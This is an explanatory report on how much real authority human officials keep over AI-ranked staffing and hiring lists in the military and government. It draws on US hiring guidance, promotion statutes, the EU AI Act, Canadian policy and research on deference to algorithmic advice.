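# Human final authority over AI-ranked staffing for government missions

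## How an AI-ranked staffing decision is made, and what the mission owner can change

Some armed forces and civilian agencies use software to rank or screen people for missions, commands, posts and short assignments. The software compares each person's record with a description of the work and produces an AI-ranked list, which orders candidates by a score for fit or expected performance. On GigEagle, a US military platform, algorithms match reservists' profiles to short-term jobs that units post. The organizations that run these tools generally say that a human makes the final choice. That human is the mission owner, the official or commander who answers for the mission and chooses who fills it. How much control the mission owner has over the choice depends on what others decided before the list arrived and on what the mission owner can still change.

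### From 400 profiles to six people

In an invented case, a storm has knocked out the communications network at a port, and a commander needs six people for ninety days to rebuild it. A personnel system holds the profiles of 400 reservists who might go. The software scores all 400 and shows the commander ten names. The commander picks six, and their home units release them.

From the commander's chair this looks like a single decision. Seven steps go into it, and other people control most of them.

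The requirement states what the team must be able to do. The commander could write it, but a staff officer working from last year's request is more likely to, and software can supply a first draft. *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, by Crosby, Thompson and colleagues, rates drafting job descriptions among the most immediately promising uses of AI for the department's civilian staff, based on a literature review and six interviews. Suppose the staff officer copies a line asking for five years' work on satellite links, but the port runs on fibre-optic cable and nobody notices the mismatch.

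The personnel office and the software vendor decide which records count and how heavily. Suppose the score combines skills and experience, each out of 100. Sergeant Ruiz has 90 for skills and 60 for experience; Corporal Hale has 70 and 85. With weights of 0.7 on skills and 0.3 on experience, Ruiz gets 81 and Hale 74.5. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, Hale gets 79 and Ruiz 72, although their records are the same. A commander who sees only the final scores cannot tell that anyone chose the weights. Many matching systems learn their weights from past data, which makes the choice harder to attribute to a person but does not eliminate it.

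The next step, the screen-out, removes candidates early, so later deciders do not see them unless someone restores them. If the form treats the satellite line as a requirement, the screen-out removes the 150 of the 400 candidates who have no satellite work, whereas treating it as a preference only moves them down the list. The difference may be one click in a menu, which is presumably why GigEagle's *Gig Manager FAQ* advises managers to mark criteria as preferred where they can.

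US civil-service hiring formally makes this split between the cut and the choice. Under the "rule of many", a selecting official may take any eligible candidate on the certificate, the list of names the official receives. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) contrasts this with the older rule, which allowed only the top three. But the certificate is itself limited. *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking* (Hinton, 2026) describes agencies as selecting from a pre-determined number of the highest-ranked candidates. Under OPM's *Sample Rule of Many Policy*, the agency's examining unit, working with human resources staff, chooses the cut-off method before the agency announces the job. In a worked scenario in OPM's *Rule of Many FAQs*, the agency fixes a cut-off score of 95 in advance. The official can then choose among candidates who scored 95 or above but cannot consider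 one who scored 94, and may have had no part in setting the cut-off. These are civilian appointments, but the port commander is in much the same position.

Software then ranks the 250 people who remain. Whoever designed the display decided that the commander would see ten names rather than thirty, listed by score rather than alphabetically. A display can steer a reader even without a ranking. One official told Crosby and colleagues about an attempt at the US Department of Health and Human Services in which software highlighted the parts of a résumé that seemed to match the job.

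The commander chooses only at this stage. The six people chosen belong to other units, so each one's current supervisor still has to release them. If one person isn't released, the commander gets only five.

### What a choice among ten leaves out

A commander who can only choose among the ten has no say over the other 390. Limiting the choice to ten cuts the number of possible six-person teams from about 5.5 trillion to 210, though nearly all of the excluded teams would be hopeless. The limit matters when it excludes people the commander would have wanted. If the software places the best network engineer in the ten 70% of the time, even a commander with flawless judgement will miss that engineer in the other 30% of searches.

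A short list can improve the decision. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models almost exactly this arrangement, in which an algorithm passes some number of items to a person, who picks one and cannot reach the rest. If the algorithm passes only one item, it has in effect made the choice, and if it passes everything, the person chooses alone. Between those extremes, the two together can find the best item more often than either would alone, even when they are equally accurate, because they make different mistakes.

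But the benefit depends on the person forming an independent view. In Donahue and colleagues' mathematical model, if the displayed order pulls the person's own ranking towards it, which they call anchoring, the pair does worse instead of better. On that reasoning, a commander who receives ten names in score order may choose less well than one who receives the same ten in no particular order. The model covers only picking the single best item, though. A commander building a team of six also has to consider how the six fit together.

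### The powers that "final authority" may include

Saying that the commander has final authority over the port team could mean that the commander has one or more of six powers.

| Power | In the port case | What the commander needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing below the top rank | Takes the ninth name and leaves the fourth | Rules that allow a departure from the order |
| Adding someone not shown | Brings in Sergeant Okafor, ranked 14th, who repaired a similar network last year | A search by name or a view of the whole pool |
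| Removing someone | Strikes the fifth name over an old quarrel with the harbour master | Permission to reject, and perhaps a reason on file |
| Changing a score or weight | Corrects a wrong certificate date, or gives cable work more weight | Fields that the commander can edit |
| Rerunning the search | Deletes the satellite line and starts again | Time, and control of the requirement |
| Leaving the post unfilled | Sends five people, or waits | A mission that can go ahead short-handed or late |

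An override is a human decision that departs from the ranking, such as choosing someone below the top rank, adding someone or removing someone. An adjustment changes a score or weight, and the software then reorders the list. An override normally affects the people the commander has in mind, but an adjustment can move dozens of others the commander has never looked at. If the display still stops at ten, some people will disappear from view and others will appear.

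The powers also differ in whom they let a commander choose. A commander whose only power is to choose below the top rank is still limited to the ten people displayed. Adding Okafor from outside the display is possible only because the commander already knew of her, so that power favours people with a reputation or a friend on the staff and does little for a capable stranger at rank 200. Rerunning the search without the satellite line brings back all 150 people whom the screen-out removed, so it looks like the strongest of the six powers. GigEagle's managers have this power and may rerun a match as often as they like.

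If reruns are unlimited, a commander who wants a friend on the team can keep changing the criteria until the friend ranks near the top, and then accept the ranking. The final record would show complete agreement with the software, so anyone reviewing the decision would also need to see the earlier searches.

Even the simplest power can carry conditions. According to *Rule of Many Part 2* (2025), a briefing on the rule, the rule of many does not change veterans' preference. A US official who passes over a veteran for a lower-ranked non-veteran therefore has to justify it. A commander may also hold all six powers and use none of them, so the US "principal basis" test, as Kupor (2026) applies it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, depends on whether an AI output or the official's own review actually supplied the justification.

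### Two meanings of "supervisor adjustment"

The candidates' current supervisors can change the outcome as well, and the phrase "supervisor adjustment" covers two quite different acts.

One possible change is to a candidate's rating or score. Suppose Okafor's supervisor updates her rating for cable repair from 3 to 4 before the search runs. Her score goes up and she moves from 14th to eighth, so she appears in the ten candidates the commander sees. The candidate who would have been tenth is no longer shown. The new rating stays in her record and will count in any later search that uses it.

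The other is granting or refusing release. Suppose the commander picks Lieutenant Brandt, ranked second, and Brandt's supervisor refuses to let him go because the unit is short of people. Brandt keeps his score and rank but is unavailable for this mission. GigEagle has a step of this kind. Supervisors must approve the temporary moves, according to Dayton Daily News' *Talent-finder*, and applicants enter their supervisor's name and email address when they apply, according to GigEagle's *Gig Worker FAQ*.

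It is clearer to use "adjustment" only for the change of rating and to call the other act a release decision. Confusing the two obscures who has the last word and distorts the statistics. A commander with every power in the table still cannot take Brandt without the supervisor's consent, unless a superior orders the move, so "final" authority over the choice does not include authority over the outcome. If Brandt drops out and the commander takes the seventh name, the finished team departs from the ranking, and an analyst who counts departures will score it as an override even though the commander followed the software. Unless the system logs the reason, a refusal by a supervisor who never saw the list will be counted as evidence of the commander's independent judgement.

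The two acts may also substitute for each other. A supervisor who wants to keep a strong performer can openly refuse to release them, which leaves a record, or can give them a lukewarm rating so that the request never comes.

### How to measure deference

Deference is how far a decider's choice moves towards the recommendation because the software gave it. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the choice moved for that reason.

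Suppose an inspector reviews a year of missions and finds that commanders chose the person the software recommended in 90% of cases. The agreement rate is then 90%, and the override rate is the remaining 10%. The commanders may have chosen many of the same people without the software, because a good commander and a good ranking will often settle on the same person independently. To estimate the ranking's effect, the inspector can look at a comparable group of commanders who worked from the same profiles without it. If 80% of that group's choices match what the software would have recommended, the ranking raised agreement by 10 percentage points.

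*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept advice by dividing the change by the largest change possible. Without the ranking, 20% of choices differed from the recommendation, so agreement could rise by at most 20 points. It rose by 10, which means the advice shifted a net 10% of all decisions, or half of those that would otherwise have differed from the recommendation. Because both figures are net, they don't show how many commanders may have moved away from a recommendation because they dislike the software. The paper's measure also misses this reaction, since it counts movement away from the advice as zero acceptance.

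*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a real example from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each bail hearing, a judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature. A risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation for every case, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. The rise was 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. The second figure alone would overstate the tool's influence, because the judge's decisions usually matched the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. By the room-for-change method, the advice closed a little under a fifth of the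 gap between 69.9% and full agreement, but it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

A bail decision has two options, but staffing from a short list has many, so agreement is harder to measure. Suppose the software ranks ten people and recommends the top six, and the commander takes five of them plus the ninth. Agreement is 83% if counted by person but zero if counted by team. Chance agreement also rises steeply when the list is short. A commander who picked six of the ten names at random would, on average, agree with the software on 3.6 of them, or 60%. An agreement rate for a staffing system means little unless its owner states whether it counts people or teams and how many names the commander saw.

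Laboratory researchers more often compare a person's final answer with their first one. The participant decides, then sees the advice and may revise. The usual measure is the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the advice in which the person then adopts it. If the commander's first picks differ from the software's in 20 cases and the commander switches to the software's pick in 5, the switch fraction is 25%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people judge when to follow AI advice, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure.

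The share of all cases in which people change their answers after algorithmic advice can understate its influence, because it includes cases where they already agreed with the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. If their first answers had differed from the advice in only a fifth of cases, and every change went towards it, the switch fraction, which counts only those disagreements, would have been 35%.

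A staffing office usually cannot calculate a switch fraction because nobody recorded a first answer before the ranking appeared. OPM's *Rule of Many Questions and Answers Clinic* describes hiring managers opening a certificate with the applicants already in order, and the port commander likewise starts from the ranked ten. The office can calculate agreement and override rates from such systems' records, but to measure deference it would have to withhold the ranking from some commanders or ask them to choose before they see it.

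Where people give numbers instead of picking names, researchers can measure partial movement. The measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the commander first rates a candidate at 60, sees that the software gives 80, and settles on 66. The weight is (66 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the commander ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. If the commander's first rating already equals the software's, the denominator is zero and the case has no weight. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down.)

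*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So a label such as "expert" seems to make people give advice more weight, whether or not the advice deserves it. Most of the tasks, such as estimating the distance between two cities, were very different from staffing.

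The average weight people give to advice can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the rest. In the paper's experiment, where 89 people estimated the mix of colours in a display, simple averaging fitted the behaviour best. But a commander must either appoint a candidate or not, so a final staffing choice will tend to look all-or-nothing even if the thinking behind it was a compromise.

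### When deference becomes a mistake

All of these measures describe how far people follow advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that it is harder to establish whether they were right to follow it, because the analyst has to know which advice was good. This is especially hard for missions, because the commander finds out how the six performed at the port but never how the other 394 would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same problem in bail cases, where nobody can observe what a person would have done under the decision the judge did not make.

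Automation bias means following automated advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. A commander shows this bias if he appoints the technician the software ranks first even though the profile on his screen shows that the technician's cable certificate ran out in March. If the profile had given no date, the appointment would have been just as bad, but it would not have been automation bias because the commander had no information contradicting the ranking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to follow automated advice too little. It also cites findings that complex tasks and time pressure, both ordinary conditions for a commander reopening a port, may increase over-reliance.

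Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what the decider already believes, such as a stereotype. Suppose a commander thinks that sailors make better network engineers than soldiers do. The commander accepts 95% of the software's low rankings of soldiers but only 65% of its low rankings of sailors, finding a reason to overrule the other 35%. If equal numbers of soldiers and sailors are ranked low, the overall agreement rate is 80%, which could look like a healthy mix of respect for the tool and independent thought. An analyst can see the pattern only by separating soldiers from sailors and low rankings from high ones.

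## What laws and official guidance require of the human decision

On 27 August 2026, Scott Kupor, the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sent federal agencies a memo with guidance on AI in civilian hiring. The guidance centers on the difference between an official who reads every file and one who signs whatever the software produced, even though both may sign the same form. The memo does not bind a commander choosing reservists for a port, but it describes in unusual detail what a human review has to contain.

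### The "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' use of AI, issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21. It classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects certain interests, including a person's access to employment. Agencies have extra duties for high-impact uses, such as testing the tool before deployment. They avoid those duties if the output is not a principal basis for the decision.

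Kupor treats the test as a factual question about what justified the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work, the official's review is the justification and the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis. A signature alone doesn't establish what justified the decision, because a person can approve a result without having their own reason for it.

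Suppose the port is also hiring a civilian network engineer, and the software ranks Dana Whitlock first of 60 applicants. One official reads her application and selects her because she rebuilt a fibre network after a flood, which would still be a reason to choose her if someone deleted the ranking. Another official selects her and writes "highest-scoring candidate" in the file, but has no case for her without the score.

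Kupor wrote the memo to speed adoption. It opens with a warning that agencies may be harming the efficiency and quality of their hiring by not using AI, and it cites a target of 80 days to fill a job. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, puts the current average at 87 days in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr explains that agencies had been too cautious, often assuming that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. The memo therefore shows them how to document that a use is not high-impact and supplies model wording.

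Speed can conflict with independent review. At ten minutes an application, reading all 60 takes ten hours. Software that finds the relevant lines in each application can shorten that work without replacing it, which is the kind of use Starr describes. But an official who spends one hour reading only the top six has left the decision on the other 54 to the software.

### What the official must review and record

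Kupor sets separate conditions for each common use of AI in hiring. When software screens résumés against minimum qualifications, it may find, extract and summarize the relevant documents. The official must consider the whole package as well as the summary, and justify the decision from the underlying documents. The software must identify the document behind each finding, and the official must be able to open it.

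Some tools write a "match rationale", a short explanation of why a candidate does or doesn't suit the job. The rationale must cite specific material from the application and factors from the job analysis. The selecting official must record an independent conclusion in the file. Kupor asks for particular care with rejections. If the official's reason restates the software's and nobody checked it against the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

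The same applies when officials in practice approve outputs without looking at the record, even if the written procedure includes a review step. The agency must then follow the minimum practices in M-25-21 or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer. The memo does not cancel the selection, and it gives the rejected applicant no claim because it creates no enforceable rights.

For high-impact uses, Vought requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment that includes an independent reviewer's findings, and continued monitoring for harm. The agency must train operators, provide suitable human oversight, and let users and the public give feedback where appropriate. Affected people should have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk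 overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year.

OMB requires an agency to test the tool if the agency admits that its officials mostly follow it. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to say that their officials review everything independently, which exempts them from the requirement. In either case, agencies must still validate their assessments against the job, check that the software applies veterans' preference correctly, and keep each hiring action auditable.

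### When software rates and ranks the candidates

Kupor's memo comes closest to addressing AI-ranked lists where it covers software that scores candidates against a crediting plan, the scoring guide an agency adopts for a job. That part also covers tools that act as the only scorer.

The ranking is typically not a principal basis if an authorized official reviews and certifies the plan and the results, considers the whole package, and justifies the outcome with identifiable evidence from the application. The official must also be able to trace each score to elements of the plan and the applicant's own responses, and confirm that the plan yields that score.

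If civilian hiring rules applied in the port case, an official would have to trace how Sergeant Ruiz got a score of 81. An official who knows the weights can recompute the score from the marks for skills and experience, but would also need to see where the 90 for skills came from, perhaps 40 points for a cable qualification and 50 for three documented repairs. Software that learned its weights from thousands of past assignments might also give Ruiz 81, but if no adopted plan yields that number, the official can certify only that the software produced it.

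Kupor is strict when nobody can trace the scores to the plan, or when the certifying official cannot review how the tool produced them. The ranking is then probably a principal basis for the decision, even if a human certifies it, and the agency should treat the tool as high-impact.

The conditions leave two gaps. The official may review a summary of the derivation, and if the same software writes that summary, a mistake can go unnoticed. For example, if the summary credits Ruiz with three repairs when the record shows two, the score would be wrong but still match the summary. Kupor's conditions for ranking also omit the explicit instruction, given for match rationales, to record the selecting official's independent conclusion. That omission matters because a correct score isn't by itself a reason to choose someone, and the official may have good grounds for choosing the candidate ranked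 ninth.

### Can an auditor check this from the file?

Kupor makes the documented record decisive, so the standard works only to the extent that a record can show whether it was met. Some of its requirements are easy to check this way, but the central one is not.

| Requirement | What the file can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The score follows from the plan | The plan, the applicant's answers and the points for each element | Whether the official checked before certifying |
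| The reasons rest on the application | References to particular documents | Whether the official or the software found them |
| The official considered the whole package | A log of the documents opened | Whether the official read and weighed them |
| The official would reach the same result from the source documents | A written statement to that effect | Whether the statement is true |

An auditor can catch obvious failures. If a rejection copies the software's wording, or an official certifies 250 scores in four minutes, that is good evidence that the official only ratified the software's output. A careful paraphrase with accurate page references is much harder to judge, because the official may have written it after real study or may have reworded the software's explanation.

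Agencies could learn more by testing the review itself. They might ask a second official to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI output, or insert a few practice files in which the software's summary contains a known error. If officials miss eight of ten planted errors, the claim that they review cases independently is hard to support, even if their files look good.

Kupor's memo allows for this. Its model determination commits an agency to reconsider if testing or audits show that its review controls are not working as documented. The memo also accepts sampling and quality assurance as ways to show that screening outputs are accurate. But it does not prescribe a test of the officials or a pass mark. An agency makes its determination once for a whole workflow, but whether that determination is true depends on what officials do in each later selection.

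### How far the US rules reach the armed forces

M-25-21 lists uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including hiring, pre-employment screening, promotion and "reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams". The last of these fairly describes sending six people to repair a port. In practice, the presumption mainly requires agencies to explain their decisions, because an agency can decide that a listed use falls outside the definition. If it does, an official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

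Military departments count as agencies under M-25-21 (Vought). The memorandum exempts the Department of Defense from listing its individual AI uses in an inventory, but not from the minimum practices. It exempts intelligence agencies from both. The Department of Defense (2024) described steps to comply with M-24-10, the OMB memorandum that M-25-21 has since replaced, and reported no waivers.

The larger exclusion is for AI that is part of a national security system. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the legal definition in its glossary entry *national security system*. The definition includes systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, and systems that the government keeps classified for national defence or foreign policy. The U.S. Code removes routine administrative applications, such as personnel management, from the mission-critical category but not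 from the classified one.

On that reading, an unclassified marketplace for short assignments would normally fall under M-25-21, while a classified tool for picking an intelligence team would not. A tool that assigns crews during an operation is a less clear case, because someone would have to decide whether its use was "routine".

The presumption may not cover people in uniform, because it refers to the terms and conditions of "Federal employment" and Vought does not say whether military service counts. Civilian staff at the Department of Defense plainly fall within it, but a lawyer could argue either way about reservists serving under orders. Even if the presumption does not cover them, the general definition might, since the presumed list is not exhaustive. Kupor's memo is less help here because it interprets the OMB rules for federal hiring and relies on civil-service law throughout.

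### Who decides officer promotions

Congress has divided authority over active-duty officers' promotions by statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Convening of selection boards*, the secretary of a military department follows regulations from the Secretary of Defense in convening the boards that recommend officers for promotion. Section 612 of Title 10 requires each board to have at least five officers, all senior in grade to the candidates, and section 613 requires them to swear to act without prejudice or partiality.

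The U.S. Code's *Recommendations for promotion by selection boards* requires a majority of a selection board to find each recommended officer fully qualified and among the best qualified. An officer cannot be promoted without the board's recommendation unless another law provides otherwise. The secretary who convened the board may not reprimand its members for their recommendations or try to coerce them.

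Every member then signs a report certifying that the board carefully considered the record of each officer whose name it received. The department's secretary reviews the report for breaches of law, regulation or the board's guidelines, and returns a defective report with a written explanation. Under section 618 of Title 10, that secretary can only recommend removing a name. The President can remove a name at any of these grades, and the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can do so for grades below brigadier general or its naval equivalent.

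The board's report goes through the Secretary of Defense to the President, who approves or disapproves it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also reviews it if the board considered officers with certain joint service. Until 1988, the statute also let the President modify the report. If a recommendation to remove an officer's name relies on information the board never saw, the officer can see that information, or a summary if it is classified, and respond. The board can keep an officer off the list and the President can reject the list, but normally neither can promote an officer alone.

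Congress has recently paid more attention to the later stages. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a new duty to notify Congress when the President or Secretary of Defense removes a name for a reason other than misconduct. A Senate committee's bill from July 2026 also proposed notification when the Secretary of Defense withholds a nomination for more than 30 days.

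Under these laws, if software removed 300 of 1,000 files and no member opened them, the board would struggle to certify that it had carefully considered every record. The Army has said that it needs new authority from Congress to use algorithms for screening. A ranking that only changed the order in which members read all 1,000 files would raise a less obvious problem, because each member could still consider every file.

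Outsiders would struggle to find out how much the ranking influenced a board's decision. Section 613a keeps board proceedings confidential, makes the deliberations immune from legal process and bars their use as evidence. Confidentiality protects members who speak frankly about colleagues, but it also prevents a passed-over officer from checking whether the board followed the software. The statutes govern promotion and would not apply to the port commander's choice of a temporary team.

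### How Europe and Canada treat the human role

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, classification starts with a system's purpose. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that scores candidates and shows recruiters a "top 5". Although recruiters may review, override or add to its recommendations, the Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Under Kupor's reading of the US rules, genuine independent review could take a similar tool out of the high-impact category.

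In another example, close to government staffing, a public administration uses software to allocate teachers or doctors to posts after an examination, based on test scores, seniority, vacancies and where candidates want to live. Candidates can appeal, but in practice the administration relies on the software's list. The European Commission places this use under the part of the Act that covers working relationships. But it exempts a tool that only checks professional accreditations against an official register, because that check has little influence on the choice.

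Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving a port commander an override button but no access to the profiles would fit poorly with those duties. But the Act focuses on whether people can intervene, and an official who can may still approve the list without reading it.

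The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a tool that only matches soldiers to missions would normally be exempt. If a civilian ministry also used the software, the exclusion would not cover that use. Under the original text, the duties on high-risk employment systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so an employer needs to check which date now applies.

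Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets the human role according to the stakes, and requires a person to make the final decision at the higher impact levels. The human check can be modest in practice, as in a pilot at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that oversees federal administration. The pilot, described in the *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*, used software from a company called Knockri to score interview answers for administrative and executive jobs against criteria the hiring manager set.

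The assessment identified nine risks, including inaccurate scores, algorithmic bias, opaque criteria and limited recourse for candidates after a discriminatory result. One safeguard was "audits or human intervention" by human resources advisers, which leaves open whether an adviser looked at every candidate's result or only a sample. An audit of 20 interviews out of 200 might reveal a pattern of bad scoring, but it would not correct a wrong score among the other 180. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expected its measures to reduce the privacy risks to a low or acceptable level. Its examples of these measures include information sessions and a support desk, but no appeal against a score.

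### Green's objection to human oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight asked of them. They may follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Requiring oversight then causes harm, because the public is reassured about a flawed tool and officials are blamed for failing to catch its errors.

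At the port, a commander would get a weak ranking and twenty minutes to choose. If the team failed, the agency could point out that the commander had final authority. The vendor and the office that bought the software would escape most of the criticism, although they had more opportunity to find the fault.

Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before adoption. Kupor's memo partly meets this standard because it requires more than a nominal review. But it lets an agency avoid OMB's testing requirements by relying on a review that nobody has to test, which is close to the arrangement Green warns about.

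The best reply to Green's objection is that an agency under pressure to fill jobs in 80 days might well keep using its ranking tool, with less oversight, if the review rule disappeared. In that case, a rule that makes officials open the files will catch some errors and give a rejected candidate a named person to question. The objection is stronger where an agency could not have defended the tool without promising human review, because the promise may then be what keeps a bad tool in use.

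The reply also holds only if human involvement has value beyond catching errors. If candidates care only about accuracy, an ineffective reviewer does nothing for them.

### Do job seekers value the human only for catching errors?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 US job seekers. Each participant made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which protections they offered. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

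| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
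| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

People did not value an appeal more when mistakes were more common, as they should if they valued it only because it can reverse mistakes. As the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the values of an appeal, the human option and the bias audit each stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting levels, the limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible change. The appeal and the human option stayed within 3 points.

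A human decision-maker's advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. Error correction predicts that this advantage would rise with the error rate. It fell overall, but the uncertainty around the fall extends beyond the 5-point limit, and the fall is not statistically significant in an alternative model. The safest reading is that a higher error rate did not make people want a human more.

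This gives some support to the reply to Green. Job seekers seem to value a route of appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them as people entitled to an answer. Wang and colleagues point out that participants may instead have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

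But one comparison in the data favours Green. Participants preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the candidates the AI had passed by only 3 points, and the gap did not grow as errors became more common. Yet only the human who received suggestions could see applicants the AI recommended rejecting. A human decision-maker can apparently make a system much more acceptable to applicants even when that person cannot help those the system wrongly screens out.

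Wang and colleagues explain that EU data protection law gives people a qualified right to human intervention when a decision is solely automated, while New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit and a notice about requesting an alternative process, but does not require the employer to provide one. Of the features tested in the experiment, participants valued the audit least.

The participants were civilians making hypothetical choices, and the experiment presented every protection as involving no delay or effort. They could also imagine applying to a different employer. A reservist whom the software ranks 40th for the port usually has no other armed force to apply to. That might make an appeal more valuable, or it might make an appeal seem pointless if the same chain of command hears it. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for people who cannot go elsewhere.

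## When an override should improve the choice: theory and statistics

Green's objection to oversight rules depends on officials being poor at telling good advice from bad. Psychologists have argued about a version of that claim since 1954, when the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines facts about a person the same way every time, with clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts case by case. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how a student would do at college. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert, or better.

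### The broken leg

A commander who makes many staffing choices will be right more often by going with group frequencies, unless something sets the particular case apart. This holds even if the commander objects that the port needs Sergeant Ruiz and not the average sergeant. Many psychologists of Meehl's time made a similar objection, that a frequency in a group could not settle anything about an individual. Meehl quotes one of them, Gordon Allport, who called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to move from an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes to a conclusion about one such delinquent.

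Meehl accepted that overriding a formula is occasionally justified. A formula might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore it. The broken leg is decisive, easy to check, and too rare to be reflected in a formula built from past cases. At the port, the equivalent would be a call from the hospital where Ruiz has just had surgery. A feeling that Ruiz sounded unenthusiastic on the phone would not qualify, though it may seem just as compelling at the time.

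Overrides go wrong when people think they see a broken leg (a decisive fact the ranking missed) and are mistaken. How much harm these mistakes do depends on the next candidate's chance of success. Suppose a headquarters fills 100 posts, and in five of them the top-ranked person has a broken leg and is sure to fail. The other 95 top-ranked people each have a 70% chance of success, and the runner-up always has a 60% chance. If the headquarters accepts every recommendation, it can expect 66.5 successes. If it replaces only the five, it can expect 69.5. Each mistaken override lowers the expected total by 0.1, so it would take 30 of them, six for every real case, to cancel the gain. If the runner-up has only a 40% chance, seven mistakes are enough.

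### Formula against judgement in hiring and promotion

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment in predicting outcomes at work or in education. With one partial exception, the formula had no information that the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more. The comparison uses validity, the correlation between a selection score and later performance. A validity of 0 means the score is useless for prediction, and 1 would mean it predicts perfectly.

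| Outcome at work | Samples | Validity of expert judgement | Validity of formula | Validity of formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Weights fitted to one group of people usually predict less well in the next group, and the last column adjusts for this. By that estimate, the formula keeps most of its lead in predicting job performance but loses all of it in predicting advancement. The training result is the weakest because it is based on only 188 people.

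Most of the work samples come from assessment centres, where candidates, often for management jobs, take tests and perform exercises while assessors watch. Two samples are military. In one, of 47 recruiters, a formula predicted training performance with a validity of 0.39, against 0.30 for the assessors. In the other, of 193 female officer candidates, the figures were 0.47 and 0.38. None of the jobs described in the meta-analysis resembles a ninety-day repair by a team of six. The formulas were also simple, mostly averages or regression equations, so the results don't establish that a modern résumé-matching tool has a validity close to 0.44.

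Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three in ten applicants and combines their data by judgement loses about a quarter of the improvement in acceptable hires that a formula would bring.

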